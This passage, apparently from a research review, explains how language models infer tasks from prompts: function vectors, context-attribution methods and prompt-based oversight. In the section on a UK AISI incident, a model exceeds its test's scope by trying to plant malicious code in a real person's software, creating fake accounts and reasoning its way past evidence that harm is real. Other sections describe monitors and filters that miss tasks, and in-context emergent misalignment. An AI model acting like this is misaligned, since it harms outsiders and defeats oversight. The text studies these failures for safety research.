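Yanaka and Yamamoto then injected function vectors and task vectors into zero-shot prompts, counting only sentences that the model had answered correctly with demonstrations. Accuracy at finding the negation word reached about 90% in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3. Accuracy at finding its scope ranged from 0% to 50%, depending on the vector and format.

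Answer length may explain part of this result, since most scope answers have several tokens and single vectors often handle those badly. But it can't easily explain all of it, because the vectors also had little effect in GPT-J when the answer was just the last word of the scope. The vectors seem to convey "find the negation" much better than "work out what it applies to". The test is weaker evidence about what a more capable model might represent, since neither model reliably beat the heuristics at these tasks in the first place.

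### Across languages

Vectors transfer better from one language to another. In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) extracted translation vectors from word pairs in three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. The pairs went from English to French, German or Spanish. The researchers then added the vectors to zero-shot prompts and checked translations of 120 words into ten languages. Each vector raised the rank of the correct translation in languages it had not been extracted from, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. For "password", a vector raised the probability of Italian "parola" by 0.11 and Spanish "contraseña" by 0.03 in Gemma 2 2B.

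Six to eight of the top ten heads were the same for every language pair. Removing a vector's direction from the residual stream also worsened translation into other languages, while accuracy on general benchmarks changed by at most two points. But a higher rank doesn't mean a correct answer, since a word that moves from 10,000th place to 5,000th is still far from being the model's output. These vectors evidently encode the task of translating more clearly than the target language. The Amsterdam researchers similarly found that function vectors from Spanish prompts favoured French words almost as much as vectors from French prompts did.

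*Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (Xue, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured classification performance instead. Qwen3 8B had to identify the emotions in a sentence, and its prompt stated the task and listed the possible labels. The table shows macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that averages performance over the emotions.

| Language of the sentence | No vector | Vector from the same language | Average of vectors from the other four |
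|---|---|---|---|
| English | 36.4 | 53.7 | 52.1 |
| German | 16.9 | 41.9 | 42.8 |
| Chinese | 18.4 | 43.5 | 43.8 |
| Spanish | 41.4 | 62.8 | 61.4 |
| Russian | 52.5 | 74.5 | 71.6 |

A vector from another language worked almost as well as one from the same language, and slightly better for German and Chinese. The prompt already supplied the labels, so the vector didn't have to convey the language of the answer, which may have made transfer easier. Xue and colleagues scored only the first token of each answer, so some of the improvement may come from getting the model to begin with a label at all.

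### From text to images

Vision-language models accept both images and text. In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024) took task vectors from five text demonstrations, such as "Greece: Athens", and patched them into prompts that contained only an image, such as a country's flag. They tested six tasks, including naming capitals, the young of animals and the colours of foods. The table shows average accuracy on image queries. Always giving the most common answer would score 14%.

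| Model | Text demonstrations in the prompt | Vector from text demonstrations | Image demonstrations in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 18% | 32% | – |
| Mantis-Fuyu | 9% | 31% | 18% |
| Idefics2 | 18% | 51% | 43% |

The vector worked better than the text demonstrations it came from. With the demonstrations in the prompt, the models often described the image instead of doing the task, so they had formed a usable task representation but didn't apply it to the image. Vectors from the language models that LLaVA and Idefics2 are based on worked as well as the vision-language models' own, at 37% and 52%. Those language models had never processed an image, so the task representation must have stayed largely the same through the later training on images.

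In Idefics2, a vector from a written instruction worked about as well as one from five demonstrations, and the average of the two worked 18% better than the demonstration vector alone. Averaging doesn't make the vector larger, as adding two vectors can, so this is better evidence than Davidson and colleagues' joint injection that instructions and demonstrations contribute different information. Luo and colleagues suggest that the instruction defines the task more generally and the demonstrations clarify the output format.

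### What a detector trained on one phrasing would catch

A monitor trained to recognise the antonym task from function-vector heads on open-ended English prompts would probably recognise many rewordings, and perhaps the same question in French, because function vectors from open-ended prompts lie close together. It would also need training examples of other tasks in that format, or it could mistake a prompt asking for a plural for one asking for an antonym.

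The monitor would probably miss multiple-choice versions, where the vector for the same relation points in a nearly unrelated direction. It might also miss written instructions, for which the model mostly uses other heads. Davidson and colleagues found that the heads used for both kinds of prompt produced more similar outputs in later layers, so the monitor might generalise better if it read those heads. They expect disguised tasks and prompts that mix several kinds of presentation to be harder to monitor.

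Concept heads seem better for detecting a relation across formats, but they have little measured effect on the answer, so a model might do the task without activating them in the usual way. Successfully transferring a vector between formats doesn't show that they share a representation, since a vector can work in a prompt whose own activations look quite different. A detector therefore has to be tested on entire formats that were absent from its training. Until then, its failure to detect the task in a new format is poor evidence that the model isn't doing it.

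## Attributing an answer to parts of the prompt

Prompt attribution, which researchers usually call context attribution, scores each part of a prompt, such as a sentence or a demonstration. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) counts in-context examples as context, along with retrieved documents and earlier dialogue, so the same methods apply to demonstrations and news articles.

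*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of attribution. Corroborative attribution identifies text that supports a statement, while contributive attribution identifies text that caused the model to produce it. If a model gets a fact wrong because it misread a sentence in the prompt, that sentence caused the answer, even though nothing in the prompt supports the answer. The methods below are contributive, and most of them count a part of the prompt as a cause if deleting it makes the original answer less probable.

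### Scoring the number prompt

The simplest method, leave-one-out, deletes one part at a time and records how far the probability of the answer falls. In the number prompt "2 → 4, 3 → 9, 5 →", the two demonstrations together raise an ideal reasoner's probability of 25 from 1/4 to 1. Removing "2 → 4" leaves a probability of 1/2, a drop of 0.50, and removing "3 → 9" leaves 1/3, a drop of 0.67. The two drops add up to 1.17, although the demonstrations together raised the probability by only 0.75.

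To see where the excess comes from, let a be 1 if "2 → 4" is in the prompt and 0 if it isn't, and let b do the same for "3 → 9". Then

P(25) = 1/4 + (1/12)a + (1/4)b + (5/12)ab

The first term is the starting probability, and the next two are what each demonstration adds on its own. The last term, the interaction, appears only when both are present. It makes up more than half of the gain of 3/4 and can't be credited to either demonstration alone, because both are needed to rule out every rule except squaring. Removing either demonstration removes the whole interaction, so leave-one-out counts it twice.

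A part's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over every possible order of the parts. "2 → 4" adds 1/12 if it comes first and 1/2 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 7/24. "3 → 9" adds 1/4 if it comes first and 2/3 if it comes second, so its value is 11/24. The two values add up to 3/4 because the interaction between the demonstrations is counted once and split equally between them.

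Interactions can also be negative. Suppose a different answer has a probability of 0.05 with neither of two examples, 0.80 with either one alone and 0.85 with both. The interaction is 0.85 − 0.80 − 0.80 + 0.05 = −0.70, which is negative because the examples are largely redundant.

| How the example is scored | "2 → 4" | "3 → 9" | Sum | Each redundant example | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added to a prompt with neither | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
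| Removed from the full prompt | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.17 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Shapley value | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Actual gain from both | – | – | 0.75 | – | 0.80 |

The individual removal scores of the two redundant examples understate their importance, because removing both makes the answer almost disappear. Such redundancy is probably common in few-shot prompts. Llama 3 8B had almost fully learned the false sums after eight demonstrations, so deleting any one of 32 should make very little difference.

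The leave-one-out score of 0.05 correctly predicts what happens if someone deletes one redundant example, and it doesn't assume that the effects of the parts add up. A reader makes that assumption by treating the scores as shares of responsibility, or by adding two of them to predict the effect of deleting both examples. Shapley values always add up because they are defined that way, so the values alone don't show whether the demonstrations interacted. For example, a prompt in which the demonstrations acted independently, with probabilities of 1/4, 13/24, 17/24 and 1, would also give values of 7/24 and 11/24.

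The scores also depend on how the prompt is divided. If the two demonstrations count as one part, that part gets the full 0.75 and the scores no longer show the interaction between them. If the prompt is divided more finely, deleting only the "4" leaves "2 →" with no output, so the answer may change because the format is broken and not because evidence is missing. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete the tokens of an excluded part but mention replacing them with a placeholder as an alternative. For inferred tasks, a shuffled-label prompt is a more specific test.

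### Attention weights and gradients

Testing each deletion requires another run of the model. Attention weights require much less extra computation, because the model computes them anyway. The usual attention method averages the attention weights from the answer tokens to each prompt token over all heads and layers, then adds up the averages within each part of the prompt. It assumes that attention reflects influence, that all heads matter equally and that their effects add up.

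These assumptions often fail. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, note that attention-based methods were accurate for some models and highly inaccurate for others. In one of their examples, a model has to find a kicker's shortest field goal in a match report. One attention head attends to the three field goal distances, while two others attend to seemingly unrelated words.

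Their method, AT2, gives each head its own coefficient:

score of part i = Σ_h θ_h · A_h(i)

Here A_h(i) is the attention from head h to part i while the model writes the answer, and θ_h is the weight given to that head. AT2 learns these weights once, by deleting random parts of many training prompts and fitting the effects, so scoring a new prompt needs no further deletions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that AT2 is about as accurate as methods that run many ablations for every prompt, and several times more efficient. AT2 can learn that some heads are more informative than others, but its scores still add up across parts, so their sum has no term for an interaction between parts.

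Attention weights have a further limitation when the parts are demonstrations. Information passes from earlier demonstrations to later ones, so a head that attends to the second demonstration also retrieves some information from the first. The attention weight shows which position the head drew from, which is not necessarily where the information originated.

Gradient methods measure how much a very small change to each token's embedding would change the log probability of the answer. ContextCite's gradient baseline adds up the absolute sizes of these effects, so it can't distinguish a part that supports the answer from one that opposes it. A gradient is a linear approximation of the model near the actual prompt, so it may not predict the effect of a change as large as deleting a demonstration. Gradients can also be tiny when the answer is already nearly certain, even if the demonstrations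 made it so.

### Fitting a simple model to many deletions

Exact Shapley values need the answer's probability for every subset of parts. Ten demonstrations have 1,024 subsets, which is manageable, but 98 sentences have more than 10²⁹. ContextCite works from a small random sample instead:

1. Choose a random subset of the parts to keep, with every subset equally likely.
2. Run the model on the shortened prompt and record the probability p of the original answer.
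3. Repeat this, typically a few dozen times.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the result from which parts were present.

The formula is

ln(p / (1 − p)) ≈ c + Σ_i w_i v_i

where v_i is 1 if part i is present and 0 otherwise, and the weight w_i is that part's score. The left-hand side is the log odds of the answer. Unlike a probability, it has no upper or lower limit, which makes it easier to fit with a straight line. The fitting procedure, known as the lasso, also pushes most of the weights to zero, because an answer usually depends on only a handful of sentences.

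In one example, Llama 3 8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. ContextCite scored every sentence using 32 shortened versions of the text. Two sentences mattered most, and the results fell into four clusters, depending on whether the shortened text contained both, only the first, only the second or neither. Removing both had nearly the same effect as the sum of removing each one separately, so an additive formula described this answer well. But the example involved looking up facts in an article, and sentences that each supply a fact are less likely to interact than demonstrations that jointly narrow down a rule.

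No additive formula fits the number prompt well. If we fit one to the four probabilities, its weights are 7/24 and 11/24, the same as the Shapley values, and each of the formula's four predictions is wrong by 5/48, or about 0.10. For example, it gives 25 a probability of 0.15 instead of 0.25 without demonstrations, and 0.90 instead of 1 with both.

Changing the scale can make the interaction smaller or larger, so a statement that two parts of a prompt "interact" is incomplete without the scale. Suppose the model gives 25 a probability of 0.99 with both demonstrations, rather than 1, which would make the log odds infinite. The interaction then accounts for 55% of the gain in probability, 29% of the gain in log probability and 74% of the gain in log odds. Log odds suit many other prompts but are the worst of the three scales for this one, because the interaction's share is largest.

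### How accurate the scores are

Researchers mostly use two measures of accuracy. The first, the top-k drop, is the fall in the answer's log probability when they delete the k parts with the highest scores. A larger drop means the method found parts that matter more to the answer. Leave-one-out is by definition perfect on this measure when k = 1, but it can do badly when k = 2 if two examples are redundant. Deleting one of the redundant examples above lowers the log probability by 0.06, while deleting both lowers it by 2.83.

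*Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) reports this measure for several methods, using the average log-likelihood of the response. Its own method, CAMAB, uses the results of earlier deletions to choose what to test next. In one comparison with k = 3, the drop was 0.917 for CAMAB, 0.879 for SHAP (which estimates Shapley values), 0.802 for ContextCite and 0.107 for random choice. In another, the figures were 0.994, 0.992, 0.719 and 0.269, in the same order. All three methods found text that affected the response, and they differed less from one another than from random choice.

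The other measure, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), tests sums of scores. Researchers repeatedly delete a random set of parts from the prompt, add up the scores of the parts that remain, and measure the probability of the original answer. The LDS is the rank correlation between these sums and probabilities, so an LDS of 1 means that both rank the shortened prompts in the same order.

The LDS can be high even when the parts' effects don't add up. For the number prompt, the Shapley values of the remaining demonstrations sum to 0, 0.29, 0.46 and 0.75, while the actual probabilities are 0.25, 0.33, 0.50 and 1. Both sets of numbers are in the same order, so the LDS is 1 despite the large interaction. The removal scores also have an LDS of 1. With dozens of parts, interactions are more likely to disturb the order, so the LDS is more informative. Cohen-Wang and colleagues concede in their AT2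 work that assuming a linear formula "may seem strong", and defend it partly by citing high LDS values. ContextCite's plots of predicted against actual log odds are a more direct check of whether the effects add up.

Other recent work focuses on reducing computation. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates leave-one-out scores by scoring large blocks of text before smaller ones and by substituting a smaller model, though smaller substitutes give less faithful scores. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) examines how few runs are enough to approximate every leave-one-out score at once, and proves its result for models that meet a stability condition. For redundant examples, both methods would approximate the misleading 0.05 with less computation.

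*AttriBoT* also describes ContextCite as an approximation to leave-one-out, but this holds only when the effects of the parts add up. ContextCite's weights reflect a part's effect averaged over prompts that are missing about half of the other parts. If we fit its linear formula directly to the probabilities of the redundant case, each example gets a weight of 0.40, while leave-one-out gives 0.05.

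### What the mechanism adds

Wang and colleagues found near-linear sums inside models, which gives some support for dividing credit among demonstrations. But each demonstration's weight depends on the other demonstrations, so its share of the credit in one prompt may not hold in another.

Effects that add inside the model also may not add in the answer's probability. Suppose the log odds of an answer start at −3 and each of two demonstrations adds 4. The probability is then 0.05 with neither, 0.73 with one and 0.99 with both. Removing either one lowers the probability by only 0.26, although the two together raised it by 0.95. The demonstrations look partly redundant because the probability is already close to 1. In this case, ContextCite's log odds would correctly show that their effects add.

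Attribution to the prompt also leaves out most of what produced the answer. In "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Egypt →", deleting the demonstrations would make "Cairo" much less likely, so they would receive high scores even though neither mentions Cairo. The model learned that fact in training, and the demonstrations only caused it to use the fact. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that if a model answers from its training and not from the context, the answer would be attributed to no part of the context. That works for a question the model could have answered anyway, but not when the context selects which knowledge to use, as demonstrations do. The demonstrations do more than select the rule behind the false sums, but even that rule builds on addition that the model learned in training.

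An explanation of "Cairo" therefore has to answer three separate questions:

- **Which text mattered?** The query did, and so did the demonstrations, jointly more than singly if they are redundant.
- **What did the model infer from it?** It may have inferred "name the capital" or "name the largest city". Paris, Tokyo and Cairo are both.
- **Why did training make that inference likely?** Perhaps lists of countries and capitals are more common in the training text than lists of countries and largest cities.

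Prompt-attribution methods address only the first. Their scores for "Cairo" could be the same whichever relation the model inferred. Extracting a task vector and injecting it into a prompt about Australia could help with the second, since the model should then answer "Canberra" or "Sydney" depending on which relation it inferred. For the third, researchers need evidence about training. Training-data attribution, which *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* treats as a separate field, tries to estimate how individual training examples affect a model's predictions. Researchers can also change the training itself, as Gibson and colleagues did when they varied the number of Markov chains.

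### Varying the prompt after a real incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, used changes to a prompt to investigate a serious incident. In July 2026, it was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model instead tried to plant malicious code in software maintained by a real person unconnected to the test, and created fake accounts to pressure that person. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the test ran with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, and Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

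During the incident, Mythos 5 described the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. An obvious explanation for the attack is that it lacked the information that they were real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by supplying that information.

Long tasks exceed the amount of text a model can read at once, so the model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious code submission and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They also prepared 16 further edits indicating or stating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the attack would have real consequences and was outside the scope of the task. They tested nine levels, from none of these edits to all 16, and ran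 the model 25 times at each level with different selections of edits. A simulator produced the results of the model's actions, so the runs could not affect anyone.

They measured two outcomes, whether the model continued the attack and what it answered when they asked about the maintainer directly. With about four edits, Mythos 5 began to state more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. The attack rate did not fall at all. With all 16 edits in place, the model continued the attack in every one of 25 runs. (A sample of that size is still compatible with a true rate of around 89%.)

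The same text can therefore strongly affect what a model states without measurably affecting what it does. An attribution method that scored the edits by their effect on the model's answers would have rated them as highly influential, even though they had no measurable effect on the attack. Six of the seven models in the main comparison, from Anthropic and OpenAI, showed some gap between the two effects. The size of the gap depended on the question, and it was clear in only three models when the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real but not whether the attack would cause harm.

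Redundancy can't easily explain why the edits had no effect on the attack. When a single edit is added or removed, other text with the same content might hide its influence, but adding all 16 together also made no difference.

When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary with all 16 edits, the share of runs in which the attack continued fell from 100% to 12% (three of 25). They tested the instruction only in combination with the edits, so the experiment can't separate the instruction's own effect from an interaction between the two. The edits might have had no effect on their own but been essential once the instruction was there, like "2 → 4" in the number prompt. Running the model with the instruction and none of the edits would show whether the edits contributed to the drop.

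The study also doesn't identify the text that originally led to the attack. The edits changed only the summary, not the system prompt, which told the model not to give up if its first approach failed. Mythos 5 also wrote most of the summary itself, so tracing its behaviour to a phrase like "persona" wouldn't explain why it wrote that phrase. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' AT2 paper proposes a related kind of attribution, from a model's final answer back to its own earlier reasoning, and long tasks seem to need something similar across many steps.

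### What the investigation could say about inference and training

When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often argued that the person was part of the exercise, using reasons that don't support that conclusion. In 90% of its responses, it cited as evidence a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 types of invalid reason, and in every instance they observed, the model used the reason to argue that the maintainer was simulated.

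The researchers also questioned Mythos 5 after each step of the attack in the runs with all 16 edits. As the attack went on, its answers more often described the maintainer as simulated. Another model, which judged only the results of Mythos 5's actions, rated the new evidence as pointing against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs, and towards a link in one. The researchers interpret this as motivated reasoning, in which the model tends towards conclusions that let it continue the task.

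That interpretation fits the evidence well, but the evidence consists of the model's own statements and written reasoning. An answer to a separate question might not reflect the state that guided the attack. In many attacks, the models' reasoning didn't mention harm.

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios to find out whether the incident was an isolated case. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 1% for Claude Opus 5 and 0% for Claude Opus 5.5. Since the scenarios were the same, the differences must come from the models.

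It is hard to say what explains the models' behavior. The newer Claude models more often suspected that they were in a test of their alignment, which could by itself make them behave better, and GPT-6 Astra usually stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. The researchers suggest that training may have rewarded reasoning that helped to complete tasks, whether or not it was valid. They call their evidence for this "relatively indirect" because they had no details of how the companies trained the models.

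### Whether deleting text is enough

For many purposes, attributing an answer to parts of the prompt doesn't require a theory of task representations. If deleting or changing a passage changes the answer, the passage mattered, which we can know without looking inside the model. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used ContextCite to find malicious text planted in a context and to cut irrelevant passages before the model answered again. Both uses require knowing only which text has an effect. Likewise, by changing text and counting outcomes, the AISI study refuted the plausible explanation that Mythos 5 attacked because its summary lacked the facts.

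For this purpose, behavioural tests can be better than internal ones because they measure the actual outcome, while a patching experiment may produce an artefact. But behavioural tests have to include changes to several passages at once. With ten demonstrations there are 45 pairs to delete, and a search that stops at pairs can still miss a task that depends on three or more passages together.

Behavioural tests can also partly show what a model inferred if researchers vary the query as well as the context. Asking about Australia distinguishes a rule that gives a country's capital from one that gives its largest city, and base-8 sums showed that Gemma 2 had mostly learned to add two without learning when to do so. However, researchers have to think of the alternative rule first. If two rules agree on every query in the test, deleting demonstrations will not reveal which one the model is using,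 and the difference will appear only on a new query where they disagree.

Looking inside a model is more useful when its statements don't match its behaviour, as happened with Mythos 5. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes for Anthropic's interpretability team that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" or "what contextual factors drove its decisions". The team also expects written reasoning to become less informative, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their steps. Neither the edits nor the direct questions could establish whether Mythos 5 represented the maintainer as a real person during the attack, but an internal measurement might have. If a probe had found such a representation, a causal test would still have been needed to show whether it affected the model's behaviour.

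Deleting text from a prompt or reading a model's activations does not show why training produced a model that draws a particular inference. Investigators apply both methods to a finished model, and two different training histories could lead to the same behaviour and perhaps even to similar activations. The developers are much better placed to find out than an outside investigator who sees only prompts and answers, because they have the training data and can retrain a model with parts of it changed.

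## Overseeing a model through its prompts

Overseers can read a model's prompts to judge what it will do or why it did something, and they can write instructions in the prompts, such as "never give medical advice", to govern what it does. Reading includes automatic filters that check a prompt before the model answers, audits of system prompts (the standing instructions that an operator gives a model), and reviews of logs afterward. Reading fails if the overseer infers a different task from the prompt than the model does, and a written instruction fails if other text in the prompt outweighs it.

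### Checking passages one at a time

Suppose a maths teacher lets pupils use a language model but doesn't want it to square numbers for them. A filter scores each demonstration in a prompt by the probability that it shows squaring. If the only candidate rules are again doubling, adding two, squaring and tripling, "2 → 4" scores 1/3 and "3 → 9" scores 1/2. A filter that blocks scores above 0.6 lets both demonstrations through, even though only squaring fits them both.

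Blocking every score of at least 1/2 would catch this prompt, but it would also block "3 → 9, 4 → 12", which shows tripling. Adding up the scores doesn't work either. The squaring prompt gets 5/6, while a prompt that only repeats "3 → 9" gets 1, even though "3 → 9" fits tripling as well as squaring.

The filter could instead keep a list of the rules that fit each demonstration. The lists for "2 → 4" and "3 → 9" have only squaring in common, so this filter would find the task. The method works for four rules, but nobody can list every task that a language model might infer.

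Developers who filter training data have a similar problem. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues showed that models can infer a fact from hints scattered across many training documents, so a model may still learn the fact after explicit statements of it are removed. *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* warns that filtering out suspicious data may not stop a model from generalising too broadly from narrow training.

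### Reading the prompt as a whole

The filter in the example fails because it divides the prompt, which it doesn't need to do. The demonstrations contain everything the prompt tells the model about the task. A person or a second language model can read "2 → 4, 3 → 9" as a whole and write "square the number". On this view, a careful reader can infer the task at least as well as the model can, even when no single passage states it.

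Davidson and colleagues relied on this ability when they had Llama 3.1 405B write their experiments' instructions from demonstrations of each task. Many of these instructions worked well in other models, so a large model can evidently describe many simple word tasks. But these were the best five of up to 400 candidates per task, and a filter would have to get the description right without knowing the intended task.

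*HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models name the rule in harder tasks. In its text adventure, a guardian's class and role determine which weapon defeats it. For example, the class might set the weapon's size and the role its colour. Six models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash, read accounts of earlier adventures. They then had to describe the rule and, separately, use it to defeat new guardians in as few attempts as possible.

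Humans outperformed the strongest model by an average of 30% at describing the rule and 13% at using it. Only seven people took part, so these margins are rough, and larger models may do better than the six tested. More important for oversight, the models' ability to describe a rule was only moderately related to their ability to use it, with a rank correlation of 0.54, compared with 0.85 for humans. Some models used the rule fairly well even though their descriptions scored close to zero.

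Part of that success was probably copying. On one task, the models did better when the right weapon was easier to guess from among those in the accounts. But models can also continue a real pattern that they can't describe. In *Elicitation Matters* (2026), a model's numerical predictions from a few data points could follow a clear shape that the model couldn't reliably name. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) points out that people, too, can learn rules they can't put into words.

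An overseer can try test queries on a copy of the model instead of relying on a description of the task. This works even when the overseer is worse than the model at inferring rules, but, as with attribution, someone has to think of the right queries.

### When the reader and the model infer different rules

Some prompts don't contain enough information to determine a single rule. Suppose the accounts in the adventure game mention only two guardians. One is a ranger and a prophet, and is defeated by a large red weapon. The other is a captain and a surgeon, and is defeated by a short purple one. Either the class or the role could determine the size, and either could determine the colour. A guardian who is a ranger and a surgeon could need any of four weapons: large red, large purple, short red or short purple.

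Zheng and colleagues chose their accounts so that this could not happen, but it can happen with ordinary prompts. Even a perfect reader could only list the four possibilities. The model's choice among them depends on its training, and a reader with different training may favour another. The model and the reader would then agree on every example in the prompt and disagree only about the new guardian.

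A reader can also be weaker than the model and miss the rule. Using a stronger model as the reader reduces that risk, but two capable models can still respond to the same examples in very different ways. Research on harmful examples provides the clearest evidence of this.

### Narrow examples and broad changes of conduct

Emergent misalignment is a harmful change in a model's behavior that extends far beyond the examples that caused it. Researchers first observed it after fine-tuning, which is further training on a small dataset. Models trained to write insecure code began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Afonin and colleagues later found that narrow examples in a prompt can have a similar effect without training.

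*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested which feature of such prompts causes the change. The researchers wrote two versions of each prompt, both containing the same eight reckless answers about either personal finance or extreme sports. In one version, these were the assistant's own earlier answers, so they served as demonstrations. In the other, they appeared in documents for the model to consult. The researchers then asked 64 questions, most on other subjects. A second model scored the replies, and a reply counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

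In a preview version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the demonstrations produced misaligned replies more often than the documents did, by 30.0 percentage points for finance and 31.6 for sports. With documents, the rate was below 1%. The gap appeared with all ten sets of examples in each subject, and it remained when the researchers kept only the 35 questions unrelated to money, physical danger, medicine or crime. On those questions, replies were misaligned 28.6% of the time with the finance demonstrations and 1.1% with the finance documents. Human raters who didn't know which prompt a reply came from found similar rates.

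One question was about feeling isolated after moving abroad. After the demonstrations, the model advised cutting off the person's social support to force them to adapt. After the documents, it suggested learning the language gradually and getting to know people. None of the demonstrations mentioned loneliness or stated a general rule such as "be reckless".

A further experiment separated the documents' content from the invitation to imitate them. The table shows the percentage of misaligned replies to the 35 unrelated questions, for finance and then for sports.

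| Documents in the prompt | No request to continue | Request to continue in the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless advice | 0.0 / 1.4 | 54.3 / 54.3 |
| Sound advice of similar length | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

The reckless advice had almost no effect by itself, and the request had none when the advice was sound. Nearly all of the effect comes from combining the two, as with "2 → 4" and "3 → 9". A filter would probably flag the reckless advice anyway, but checking the two parts separately would not show whether a prompt leaves the model's behavior unchanged or changes more than half of its replies.

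On the same kind of material, Grok 4.1 showed a smaller finance gap than Gemini, at 10.9 points. When asked to continue, Grok often imitated reckless answers from its own earlier turns but hardly ever the same answers from a tool, whereas Gemini imitated both. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no gap. If an overseer asked one of these three how it would respond to the prompt, the answer could be accurate about that model but wrong about Gemini. Gemini's finance effect was strongest with two to eight examples and weakened as the number grew, because the model refused more often.

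The examples can also be individually harmless. Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, gave models questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's life, such as his birthplace and favourite music. No single answer identified him, and none was about ethics or politics. With around six such facts in the prompt, Llama 3.3 70B abruptly began to answer as Hitler when asked about its identity. Its average alignment score on 38 broader questions fell from about 91 to 74. GPT-4.1 also took on the identity, but its behaviour changed less.

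Lists of German cities, Israeli dishes or bird names had essentially no such effect, even with 90 examples. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the facts have to point to a character who is well represented in the training text. This is consistent with the Bayesian account of how a model recognises a known task, except that here it recognises a person from facts that each fit many people but together fit very few.

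*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) used similar lists for 15 historical characters and added controls. The study trained a linear probe on the model's activations to distinguish true statements from false ones. With a character's facts in the prompt, the probe gave higher scores to falsehoods the character would have believed than to other falsehoods on the same topics. Neutral facts and shuffled facts from other characters did not reproduce this difference, so it depended on facts that fit the character. The falsehoods the character would have believed still scored close to other false statements, so the prompts had changed what the model said much more than what it represented as true.

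That result supports the view that a character inferred from a prompt is mostly a role the model plays. When a commenter on Berczi and colleagues' work tried a similar prompt, Llama 3.3 70B often described the person behind the answers instead of imitating him. In one reply, it connected him with Germany and Austria in the late 19th and early 20th centuries. Berczi and colleagues had also seen this behaviour and agreed that the effect is largely role-play. This helps overseers who read whole prompts, because a model can sometimes state much of what the facts in a prompt imply together.

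Findings about fine-tuned models may not apply to prompted ones. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) could predict fairly well which questions a fine-tuned model would answer badly. Answers tended to be worse for questions that were closer to the training data in the model's activations before fine-tuning. The researchers found no such trend for characters they induced through a prompt.

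### Instructions against demonstrations

An overseer who writes instructions needs the model to follow them even when the rest of the prompt suggests something else. To test this, Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, put an instruction in the first user message, such as to translate every question into Russian. They followed it with 1 to 50 prewritten exchanges in which the assistant did something else, such as translating into French. Then they asked a new question and checked whether the model obeyed the instruction or continued the pattern.

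Some instructions called for varied answers, such as translations, code or replies in a certain tone. Others called for a fixed phrase, such as "USA" where the earlier answers were "EU". The table shows how often each model followed the instruction, averaged over 12 conversation lengths. "Half-way point" is the smallest number of contrary exchanges at which the model followed the instruction at most half the time.

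| Model | Varied answers | Half-way point | Fixed phrase | Half-way point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70% | 22 | 99% | never |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67% | 22 | 49% | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62% | 16 | 41% | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 16 | 89% | 50 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57% | 43 | 10% | 1 |
| Kimi K2 | 54% | 11 | 13% | 2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 42% | 6 | 4% | 2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 38% | 6 | 8% | 2 |
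| Gemma 3 12B | 32% | 4 | 26% | 3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 32% | 6 | 1% | 1 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 22% | 3 | 11% | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 2 | 2% | 1 |
| Hermes 4 70B | 4% | 1 | 2% | 1 |

(A separate comparison in the same paper gives 17% for GPT-5.2 with fixed phrases.)

In these results, whether the instruction or the contrary exchanges prevailed varied by model. Hermes 4 abandoned the instruction after a single contrary exchange, while Llama 3.3 kept to fixed phrases nearly every time. For fixed phrases, scores on two standard benchmarks of knowledge and instruction-following did not predict which models would keep following the instruction.

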